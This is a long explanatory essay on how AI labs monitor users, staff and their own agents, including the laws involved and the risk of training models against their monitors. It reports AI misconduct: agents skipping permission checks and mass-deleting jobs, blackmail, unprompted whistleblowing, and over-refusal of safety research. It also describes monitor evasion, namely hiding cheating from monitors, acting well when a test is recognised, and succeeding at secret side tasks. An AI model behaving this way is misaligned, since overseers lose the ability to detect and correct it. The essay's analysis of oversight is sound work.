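|---|---|---|
| Account details without conversations | 224 | 620 |
| Conversations and other content | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 10 | 28 |

OpenAI therefore made more referrals of its own in three months than it received requests for content in the previous six. Requests for content normally have to meet a legal standard, such as a judge's warrant, while OpenAI sets its own standard for referrals. American law requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they find, and OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. There is no general rule on when providers should report a threat.

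The known referrals have had different outcomes. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* that a Florida man who told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. In Brazil, police held a farmer for 54 days over an alleged plan to kill his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If that is correct, investigators couldn't see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether he was using it to write fiction.

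Anthropic also reports threats. In August 2026 it told San Francisco police about a user who claimed to have bought a rifle and named the company's chief executive as the target. The user wrote this on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic contacted the police the following Tuesday morning. The user, who said it was a joke, had not been arrested or charged by early September.

Florida deputies arrested a woman whose messages to Claude allegedly threatened a sheriff's office. She said she used Claude as a diary. The account of Anthropic's role comes from the arrest report, and the company had not confirmed it when Tech Times UK published *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026). The consultant Markus Brinsa does not object to either referral, but he points out in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic's policies don't explain who decides, how quickly,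 or by what threshold.

A company that reads conversations for misuse will sometimes learn of a planned killing, and few people would want it to do nothing. The objection is to letting the company set the threshold for reporting entirely by itself. After Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI has a strong reason to report doubtful cases, because the public will hear about an attack it failed to report but probably won't hear about most of the innocent people it reports. A law could set the threshold and require providers to publish how many referrals proved unfounded.

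### What the courts obtained

The order that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats for the newspapers' copyright suit covered most consumer accounts, but not business customers with zero data retention. In June 2025 a ChatGPT user asked to join the case, arguing that the order created a mass surveillance programme. Judge Wang refused, writing that the order only required a private company to keep certain data for a lawsuit, and that courts are not a law enforcement agency. Users therefore had to rely on OpenAI to argue for their privacy in the case.

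The two sides agreed to end the general duty to preserve new data, and Wang approved their agreement in October 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved, which could include chats that users had deleted that summer. It also had to continue preserving data from accounts linked to web domains that the newspapers had identified.

In January 2026, the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the separate order requiring OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. OpenAI had objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. Stein thought anonymisation and the court's confidentiality rules protected users well enough, and noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

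OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that the law should give such conversations the same protection as talks with a doctor or lawyer, with exceptions for threats to life and other serious misuse. That would make it much harder for a newspaper to obtain them in a copyright case.

In February 2026, Jed Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude about his defence were not privileged. Investigators had seized the exchanges from the defendant and did not need Anthropic's help. One of Rakoff's reasons was that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose them to the authorities, so the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality. By that reasoning, each additional use listed in a provider's policy can weaken users'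 claim to privacy against parties other than the provider.

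## Monitoring staff and internal AI agents inside labs

AI labs also keep records of how their own employees use AI. Much of this use now goes through agents, models that open files, run commands and change code with little supervision. Suppose an agent deletes 300 stored experiments from a computing cluster. To judge whether the agent made a serious mistake, a reviewer needs to know whether an engineer asked it to delete those experiments or only to clear out temporary files. A log detailed enough to oversee the agent therefore also records what the employee wanted, when, and often why.

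A lab that closely monitors its AI agents also ends up monitoring its staff, even if it doesn't intend to. If the lab keeps logs that could help it detect a model sabotaging an experiment, a manager could use the same logs to see how long an engineer was away from their desk.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic monitors its internal agents mainly because a model with access to company systems might tamper with safety research or plant flaws in code. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the system as of February. For more than 90% of employees, an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands produced by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A second model removed common false alarms, and software summarised the remaining transcripts. A researcher then read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, roughly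 one for every 500 flags.

According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), by April one monitor read only what the model wrote, while another also read the prompts, which include employees' instructions. The second monitor sampled 25% of the consequential actions taken by the most common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. Researchers read about 50 transcripts a week.

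These rates understate how much of each session is monitored, because a check can include the earlier part of the session. Random sampling would check a session of ten actions at least once about 94% of the time at the 25% rate and 2% of the time at the 0.2% rate. Software therefore probably reads most of an employee's sessions with a common coding agent, and colleagues probably read few or none.

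The February appendix and the April section on monitoring contain much less about secondary use. Neither states how long the logs are kept, whether a manager or leak investigator may search them by employee name, or what a reviewer should do on finding that the employee, not the agent, broke a rule. Staff report strange model behaviour on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, where a description of what the agent did could easily reveal whose task it was.

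This is not evidence that Anthropic misuses the logs. The reports are about catastrophic risk, and the company may have internal rules on these points. Technical employees can also read passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of the April report, so they may know more than outsiders about how it monitors them.

The system would also need some changes before it was much use for staff discipline. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its monitor had flagged two incidents in which a model mistakenly deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but that neither reached a reviewer. This was probably because the later filters concentrated on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. Filters that discard mass deletions would be unlikely to flag minor staff misconduct, such as taking a long lunch. But the filters are partly language models, so someone could redirect them by rewriting their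 instructions, and Anthropic updates the filters regularly.

Anthropic's security team monitors servers and employees' computers for outside attackers and malicious insiders. The company designed these systems to catch people, but the February report also counts them as a partial defence against misaligned models.

Outside reviewers have concentrated on the models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, assessed the August risk report's section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. Reviewers with that remit can ask whether the monitor would catch a dangerous model, but they have no particular reason to ask who else reads the logs.

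### Why gaps and short retention are dangerous

Monitoring staff less can protect them, but it can also leave harmful agent actions unlogged. As of February, a small minority of Anthropic's employees had opted out of the monitoring, for example because they used Claude Code with customers' data and the monitor could not yet protect those data well enough. The August report, as ai.rud.is recounts, describes how an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. That agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs.

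Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but can't confirm this without a log. The employee also had no record of what they had asked the agent to do. At the end of August, the company announced that it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

Old records can also reveal incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. A later search found a fourth, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's next scan, which covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including logs from agents and from training. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed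 those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

If Anthropic had deleted every transcript after 30 days, nobody would have found the January incident in August. Most of these transcripts came from tests and training, so keeping them exposes employees much less than keeping their daily requests would. A lab could reasonably keep the two kinds of record for different periods.

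### Meta records its employees to train AI

Meta's Model Capability Initiative collected data on staff for the original purpose of training models. From April 2026, it recorded keystrokes and mouse movements on employees' computers so that the company's models could learn how people do everyday tasks. Most employees had to take part, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026). The programme reportedly also recorded their screens. Some staff circulated a petition against it.

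Reuters reported in April that Meta had promised to use the data only to train models, not to assess performance. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, also assured staff that the data would be "tightly controlled", according to *Meta's Program That Spies on Every Employee's Computer Just Blew Up* (Landymore, 2026).

In June, Meta confirmed an incident involving the data and paused the programme while it investigated. It said it had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed anything. According to an internal security notice and screenshots that Business Insider reviewed, any employee could have opened colleagues' AI prompts, private conversations, transcriptions and information about their performance.

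A single fault broke Bosworth's promise about access. Meta had collected the data to train models, but after the fault a manager could have used it to judge a subordinate, and a curious colleague could have read a private conversation, without Meta deciding on a new purpose for the data.

Meta's programme had a legitimate aim, since models that operate computers need examples of people doing so, and staged examples may leave out the interruptions and mistakes of real work. But Meta could have paid volunteers to record selected tasks. Although this would have produced less data, the volunteers could have closed their private messages before recording.

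### Usage statistics and leaderboards

Labs use other staff records for research and management. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, published in December 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August 2025. Respondents said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. In the transcripts, Claude's average longest run of consecutive actions between human instructions grew from about 10 to 21.

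The survey figures are employees' own estimates, given to an employer that sells the product. The transcripts are a useful check on what people remember. The sabotage monitor reads the same kind of record, so one collection can serve both safety and productivity research. The study reported group results, which do little harm to any individual, but a manager with the underlying data could produce a list of names instead.

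In April 2026 The Information reported that a Meta employee had built an internal leaderboard ranking colleagues by how many tokens (the small units of text that models process) they used. The leaderboard went offline soon after the report. It was apparently not an official tool, but Business Insider had reported in November 2025 that Meta would make employees' "AI-driven impact" part of their performance reviews from 2026.

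Ranking staff by token usage rewards them for using more tokens, so some will give agents pointless work. This is the problem Holmstrom and Milgrom described, since tokens are easier to measure than good work. The ranking could also harm safety monitoring, because if staff leave agents running to climb it, more of the sessions the monitor samples will be of no interest.

### Searching messages for leakers

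In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI used a special version of ChatGPT to find employees who had leaked information. The report relied on one person familiar with the matter, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the system works as follows:

1. A news article about the company's internal affairs appears, and the security team gives the text to the chatbot.
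2. The chatbot searches internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails for the same information.
3. It suggests files or channels that the information may have come from, and shows who had access to them.

It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

Companies have good reason to protect their secrets, and security teams have long compared leaked documents with lists of who had access to them. Language models make this much easier because they can recognise paraphrases and search every message in the company each time an article reports leaked information.

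A list of people with access is still weak evidence. Suppose an article contains two secret facts. One appeared in a document that 200 people could open and the other in a channel with 90 members, and 15 people had access to both. Even if one of the 15 was the source, the other 14 are innocent, and all 15 may be innocent if the source heard both facts from a colleague over lunch. Investigators who read the private messages of everyone on the list will mostly read those of innocent people.

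The employees wrote these messages to do their jobs, so searching them for leakers is a secondary use. An agent log would make the search more revealing, because it could show who had asked an agent to find or summarise the leaked facts, as well as who could have done so.

### The recording device at OpenAI

The case for monitoring insiders is much stronger when the suspected conduct is espionage. On 9 October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Officials believe the recorder was meant to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026).

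Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the following Justice Department allegations. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found the recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Security cameras had filmed the engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to enter it. On 5 October he went in and appeared to look behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left in another room and found a similar device with his wallet and ID.

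Prosecutors also cite records of software use, alleging that the engineer repeatedly used a productivity tool to ask about OpenAI's buildings, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars before the recorder was installed. The complaint cites chatbot prompts about building a recording device. The engineer pleaded not guilty in November, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng, and no court has yet tested this evidence.

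If the allegations are true, they show what records of tool use can add. An insider already has a badge, an account and a reason to be in the building, so controls designed for outsiders offer little protection. Each question about a meeting room looks innocent until someone connects it with the others and with a hidden recorder. A thief who copied a model's weights could run it without safeguards, and Anthropic acknowledges in its February report that its protections for weights are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders.

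In the OpenAI bugging case, staff found the recorder behind a television. The case is therefore better evidence for keeping records and searching them once there is a specific suspicion than for using software to assess every employee all the time. Some protections don't require reading anyone's messages. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers want AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. Anthropic has already reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data.

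### Whistleblowers appear in the same records

Suppose a safety researcher discovers that a lab released a model without running a test it had promised. The researcher asks an internal agent to collect the relevant test plans and emails, then sends them to a regulator. Another employee uses an agent to collect similar files for a competitor. Both have gathered sensitive documents outside their normal work, and a monitor looking for theft should flag both. The two cases differ in who receives the files, which the log may not record.

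A lab can't build an insider-threat monitor that reliably avoids identifying whistleblowers. It could instruct reviewers to ignore reports to regulators, but the reviewers would first have to recognise such a report, and by then they would know who made it.

Executives sometimes try to find out who wrote an anonymous letter. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, asked the bank's security staff to identify the author of one about an executive the bank had hired. British regulators found that Staley had a conflict of interest and should have stayed out of the matter, and in 2018 they fined him about £642,000. The security staff never identified the author, but they might have if they could have searched a log of everything employees had asked an AI agent.

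Anthropic (2026) publishes a policy on reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and on preventing retaliation against people who report them. A policy like this can reassure staff, but an employee considering reporting the company's leaders has to trust those leaders to follow it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some of these employees, namely those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the most capable models. Their employer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The largest developers must also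 provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A record showing that a manager searched for the employee's name the day after the report would be strong evidence of retaliation, provided the company logs its own searches and a court can obtain the logs.

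But SB 53 restricts how an employer treats whistleblowers without regulating how it uses monitoring data. A lab may still search agent logs to find out who wrote an anonymous report, as far as SB 53 is concerned, and an employee who drafts the report with the company's own agent may already have given up anonymity. The law's whistleblower provisions also don't cover leaks to journalists, which OpenAI's tool is reportedly used to find. Staff outside safety roles have to rely on other laws, such as California's general protection for employees who report legal violations.

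California's privacy law limits secondary use more directly. It has fully covered employees' data since 2023, and it requires companies to use personal information only in ways proportionate to the purpose they collected it for, or to another compatible purpose they have disclosed. Employees generally can't sue over violations of that rule, so they depend on the state to enforce it.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects a wider range of workers than SB 53, and since August 2026 it has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. People who handle a report must keep confidential the whistleblower's identity and any information that could reveal it. The directive protects whistleblowers who go to the press only in some cases, such as when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger. Like SB 53, it has no express rule against searching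 ordinary work logs for a whistleblower, but in Europe such a search must also comply with workplace monitoring law.

### When an employer may read the log

The leading European case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*. In July 2007 a Romanian company recorded an engineer's messages on a Yahoo Messenger account that it had asked him to set up to answer customers. When he denied using the account privately, the company produced a 45-page transcript that included intimate messages to his brother and fiancée. It then dismissed him for breaking its ban on personal use. In September 2017 the European Court of Human Rights said that an employer cannot "reduce private social life in the workplace to zero", and held by 11 votes to 6 that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life.

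The court told national judges to consider six questions:

1. Did the employer clearly tell the employee about the monitoring in advance?
2. How much did it monitor, for how long, and how many people saw the results?
3. Did it have legitimate reasons? Reading the content of messages needs stronger reasons than recording that someone sent them.
4. Could it have used a less intrusive method?
5. What happened to the employee, and did the employer use the results for the aim it had declared?
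6. Were there adequate safeguards, especially against reading content without prior notice?

The fifth question limits secondary use. If a lab announces a log for catching dangerous agents and then uses it to discipline an employee for working slowly, a court would count that against the lab. The court would probably be more sympathetic if the lab disciplined the employee for deliberately disabling an agent's safeguards, because that use of the log is close to the declared aim.

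These factors are not absolute conditions. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the same court accepted hidden cameras in a supermarket where managers had a reasonable suspicion of serious theft. The cameras ran for only ten days, in an area open to the public. A lab could cite that judgment to defend a secret search of one suspect's records after finding a hidden recorder, but it would have more difficulty defending a search of everyone's messages after each unwelcome news article.

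The French data-protection authority, CNIL, applied the GDPR to more continuous monitoring in December 2023, when it fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million. Workers' handheld scanners recorded each task, and the company used the data to track, among other things, whether someone had scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the last one and whether a scanner had been idle for ten minutes or more. The CNIL accepted that managers needed some live data to run the warehouse and help workers in difficulty, but considered it excessive to keep every worker's detailed data for 31 days and use them to assess performance. Amazon disputed the findings and appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, so the CNIL's decision alone doesn't settle French law.

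Agent logs could support similar measurements. They record when each instruction arrived, so anyone with access could calculate how long an engineer went between instructions, even though the lab kept those times only to reconstruct what the agent did.

In Germany, an employer whose staff have elected a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technical systems for monitoring behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this rule to any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A log of what staff ask AI agents to do would almost certainly qualify, so a lab could not avoid negotiating by promising to use the log only to monitor the agents.

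## When a monitor is also used to train the model it watches

If an AI lab uses a monitor's flags as a training signal, rewarding or correcting the model based on them, the training changes the behaviour the flags are supposed to measure. A company that searches its logs can't rewrite its employees' habits directly in this way, though employees who learn of the searches may change how they behave.

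Labs do much of their training by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program called reward code scores each attempt (an "episode"), and training makes whatever the model did in the high-scoring episodes more likely. To train on a monitor's flags, the lab deducts points from an episode's score for each flag.

Suppose honest work on a hard programming task earns 0.6 points on average, faking the result earns 1 point, and a flag from the monitor subtracts 1 point. If the monitor catches 90% of fakes, faking earns an average of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and training steers the model towards honest work. But the model may occasionally produce a kind of fake that the monitor catches only 10% of the time. Those fakes earn 0.9 on average, more than honest work, so training makes them more common. This can happen without the model intending to deceive, because training favours whatever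 scores well.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Fifty flags with two explanations

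Suppose a monitor catches 900 of 1,000 bad episodes. The lab trains the model on the monitor's flags, and afterward the monitor flags 50 episodes.

| | Bad episodes | Share caught | Flags | Missed | Flags from a held-out monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 | 800 |
| Afterwards, if the model behaves better | 56 | 90% | 50 | 6 | 45 |
| Afterwards, if it mostly avoids the flag | 500 | 10% | 50 | 450 | 400 |

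The same ambiguity arises when people who know about a monitor hide their misuse instead of stopping, but here the lab has caused it. In the last row, the model misbehaves half as often as it did before training, but the monitor misses 450 bad episodes, up from 100. A lab that worries mainly about undetected sabotage would have been better off not training on the flags.

The lab can tell the two outcomes apart with a held-out monitor, whose results it keeps out of training. In the example, this second monitor catches 80% of bad episodes, so it flags about 45 if the model has improved and 400 if it hasn't. It can be worse than the first monitor as long as its catch rate stays the same during training, which requires it to rely on different evidence from the first. If both monitors look for the same signs in the same text, a model that has learned to evade one will probably evade the other.

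A lab can also make a held-out monitor less reliable without training on it, by using it to choose between models. Suppose engineers make 20 versions of a model and release the one with the fewest held-out flags. If each version has a 5% chance of having accidentally learned to avoid that monitor too, the chance that at least one has is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That version would probably have the fewest flags, so the engineers would release it.

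### Anthropic's separation rule

In its April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic uses the word "Goodharting" for a model learning to do well on a safety test in a narrow way that doesn't carry over to other situations. To prevent it, the company adapts a standard practice in machine learning and keeps three things apart:

1. The "outer layer" of oversight consists of monitoring during training, audits and monitoring in use. Engineers don't train against it, and they don't keep adjusting a fix until it reports fewer problems.
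2. When the outer layer reveals a fault, staff build a simple, fixed test that recreates it, and try out possible fixes on that test.
3. The data that actually go into training come from a third source, which resembles neither of the others.

Suppose a monitor finds that an agent deleted a colleague's files to free up disk space. Engineers might write 200 test cases about full disks, but train the agent on cases about calendars and email in which it has to leave other people's things alone. If the agent then stops deleting colleagues' files in real use, it has probably learned to leave other people's things alone in general.

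The separation isn't complete, since Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors' findings "inform our training process indirectly". When staff first tried Mythos Preview, for instance, it sometimes gave itself extra permissions or destroyed things while cleaning up. Anthropic added training tasks that penalised this behaviour, without testing them against its evaluations. The tasks gave points only for avoiding the behaviour, not for finishing the job. In the programming example, that would remove the 1 point for a successful fake, so a well-hidden fake would earn less than honest work.

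In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that using monitoring results for anything beyond a last-resort alarm will push models towards obfuscation. He adds that people tend to manage whatever they know they will measure, even if they never train on it directly.

This seems right about the direction of the pressure, but no lab could avoid that pressure entirely. Even a lab that scraps a model because of an alarm and trains another has let the monitor shape its models. The amount of feedback matters more than whether there is any. One finding that leads to one fix carries little information about the monitor into training, while hundreds of rounds of fixing and rechecking could carry a great deal. Outsiders would therefore want to know how often Anthropic goes back to the outer layer, as well as whether it follows the rule.

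One of Anthropic's tests suggests how much a monitor's feedback can help a model evade it. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of cheating so that its training monitor would be less likely to notice. After a single attempt, the monitor still caught every kind of cheating often enough for Anthropic to treat the cheating as a severe problem. When the model had up to 50 attempts and could read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the kinds fell below that threshold. (Anthropic corrected the report three days later to say that it had tested only one key component of the monitoring system.) Anthropic considers the second result unrealistic because it doesn't train against this monitor, but that reason would no longer hold if it started to.

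### How reasoning text reached the reward code

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Labs monitor this text because it sometimes contains plans to cheat. If they also reward a model for reasoning that looks harmless, it may learn to write harmless reasoning and cheat anyway. Anthropic therefore has a policy of not training against monitors that read the reasoning.

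In April, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, the reward code included preference models, which rate a model's responses and could have penalized some of that reasoning. The error also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

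Anthropic doesn't know how much difference the error made, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's ability to reason unseen or keep secrets. In one test, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor detecting it. In runs with long reasoning, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly 0% for previous models. But the error had also affected Opus 4.6, so comparing the two models can't show whether it contributed to the higher success rate. Anthropic would have to train the same model again without the error to find out, which would be very expensive.

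The effects of training pressure can also pass from one model to the next. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Traces of a training practice can therefore remain in later models after a lab has stopped using it.

The error is a case of unintended scope drift. Anthropic was collecting the same text as before, but a program that should not have had access could now read it and change the model's scores. Koops's account of function creep assumes that people take a step without seeing its importance, but here nobody knowingly took one, so there was no proposal to question.

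### Who could have caught the error

Customers don't see how a lab trains its models, and data-protection authorities have little say over practice tasks that contain no personal data. The engineers might not have noticed a problem from the results either, because reasoning that becomes more presentable can look like an improvement.

Anthropic was best placed to notice the error, but at first it didn't. Its February report, which focused on Opus 4.6, included a section headed "Little significant contamination or Goodhart's Law risk". Two months later, the company disclosed that the error had affected Opus 4.6. An outside reviewer who had only the February report could not have known about the error.

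Publishing the error let others criticise it. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research welcomes the disclosure but treats the error as the latest of several. It says the error "significantly reduces our confidence" that the model's reasoning would reveal an intention to misbehave.

The problem also affected later models. According to the investment site Webull's summary of Anthropic's August risk report, reasoning leaked into the reward calculations for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in at least 2.7% of episodes, and new controls are meant to reduce this to below 0.1%. Some of the leaks may have happened before the April disclosure, so the figure doesn't show that an earlier fix failed. It is also a lower bound, so the full extent is unknown.

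Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have asked for an external review of the August report, but Mowshowitz points out that it had not.

Labs could also host independent evaluators. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that these evaluators test specific claims, for example that monitors cover every internal use of a lab's agents. Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation that Hobbhahn leads, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. An evaluator with access to the training code could have checked which programs read the reasoning text. However, the proposal covers agents the lab already uses internally, so evaluators would need a wider remit to catch an error in training.

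### The case for training on known faults

A lab that leaves a known fault unfixed to protect its measurements also takes a risk, often with other people's work or safety. In the example above, bad episodes fall from 1,000 to 56 if training on the flags succeeds. Flags from real use can also be the best evidence of what needs fixing. Anthropic writes that the most concerning early behaviour of Mythos Preview was discovered during complex internal work, not in its evaluations.

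Anthropic's response depends on the fault. If a model refuses harmless requests, the company may simply add examples of the right behaviour. If a model has found a way to score well without doing the task, engineers repair the task or its scoring so that cheating no longer earns a high score. Penalising the cheating would instead give the model an incentive to hide it.

Anthropic says it waits to fix subtler faults until it is confident that it understands the cause. For instance, when a model recently refused too many requests for help with AI safety research, staff traced the refusals to an imbalance between existing sets of training data, which had made the model too likely to refuse prompts written in a certain style. They corrected the imbalance without adding training data about safety research. Blackmail by AI agents took longer to fix. The company spent several months developing a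 remedy, using training data very unlike the test that had revealed the problem.

Anthropic has deliberately left some faults alone, including a tendency to whistleblowing, in which a model reports suspected wrongdoing on its own initiative. The company says it hasn't investigated the cause thoroughly enough to fix this in a principled way. That is honest, but it leaves users with the behaviour until the company prioritises the investigation.

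Training a model against a monitor's flags seems easiest to defend when the lab has another way to check the result. If the monitor flags an agent for deleting files, engineers can train against that and then check the disk. When the flagged intention appears only in the model's reasoning, they have no comparable record to check, and training may have stopped the model from writing the intention down without removing it.

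### Reasoning may become harder to monitor anyway

Even if developers keep a monitor's flags out of training, other parts of development can still undermine the monitor. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called the ability to monitor models' reasoning promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how each development decision might affect it.

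OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examined several of those decisions by measuring how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and some design changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models can increase models' control over their written reasoning. Both measures are imperfect stand-ins for how well a monitor would work, but the researchers conclude that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

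In March, OpenAI had found that models had surprisingly little control over their reasoning, which it called "good news", and that more training after the initial stage reduced that control further. The November study found that reinforcement learning, which is part of that later training, can increase this control. Labs therefore need to repeat such measurements for each new model.

It may be possible to reverse some of the loss without training on flags. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a final stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. Their measure is mutual information:

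*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is a reader's uncertainty about the output *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning *C*. If a model is equally likely to give a safe or an unsafe answer, the reader starts with one bit of uncertainty. The reasoning scores one bit if it fully reveals the answer and zero if it reveals nothing about it.

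The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them because it had been trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in every case. Since the method doesn't use a monitor's flags, the lab can keep its monitors for checking the result. But even informative reasoning may let a reader predict what a model will do without revealing why.

### From research tool to production monitor

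If written reasoning becomes less useful, labs can turn to interpretability research, which studies a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued a full understanding of models' internal mechanisms but has shifted towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

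*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's activations into text. The tool consists of two copies of the model. One learns to describe activations in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activations. But training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, and a plausible one may be wrong.

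Anthropic used this research tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. By December, Anthropic was running production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Looking inside a model can serve as the independent check that a held-out monitor provides. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, its rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%. As *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts, the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Researchers partly suppressed the internal signal associated with that recognition, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. (This has nothing to do with the 8% of training episodes in the later error.)

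These tools will be harder to keep independent as they are used for more purposes. Lindsey's team uses interpretability to catch misbehaviour, to investigate its causes and to anticipate how training will shape future models. The last two uses are meant to influence training, so the same tool could be used to help design a fix and then to check whether it worked. In April, Anthropic said that it does not train against monitors based on activations, apart from any effect of the exceptions it disclosed. It would also need to apply the separation rule to each new use of the tool.

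Activations can also contain information about the user. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool could reveal traits the model had inferred from the context, such as a user's gender or occupation. They took this as evidence that the tool's descriptions were informative. On live customer traffic, a monitor built to show whether Claude is misbehaving could therefore also show what Claude has inferred about the user.

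## Ways to hold a monitor to its purpose, and what they cost

An operator can promise to use a monitor for one purpose only, or it can make other uses difficult even for its own staff. A promise is easy to make, but the operator can reword it later, as Anthropic did with its retention terms. Technical and organisational barriers are harder to undo, but they cost money and hinder some legitimate work.

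The simplest barrier is to keep less data. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) review experiments on search, recommendation and image recognition in which each extra batch of data improved the results less than the one before, and conclude that many systems could work with much less data than they use. Flock Safety cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of police abuse, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. But deletion also has drawbacks. Biega and Finck point out that a company without sensitive details about its users finds it harder to check whether its system treats different groups fairly. And a misuse monitor that deletes all its data after a day will miss an attack that takes a week.

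### Leaving the conversations with the customer

Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a way to search for misuse across many requests without their own staff reading the text. The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day retention rule prompted both designs. Anthropic describes its version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), roughly as follows:

1. The customer stores its prompts and the model's outputs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, access rules and audit logs.
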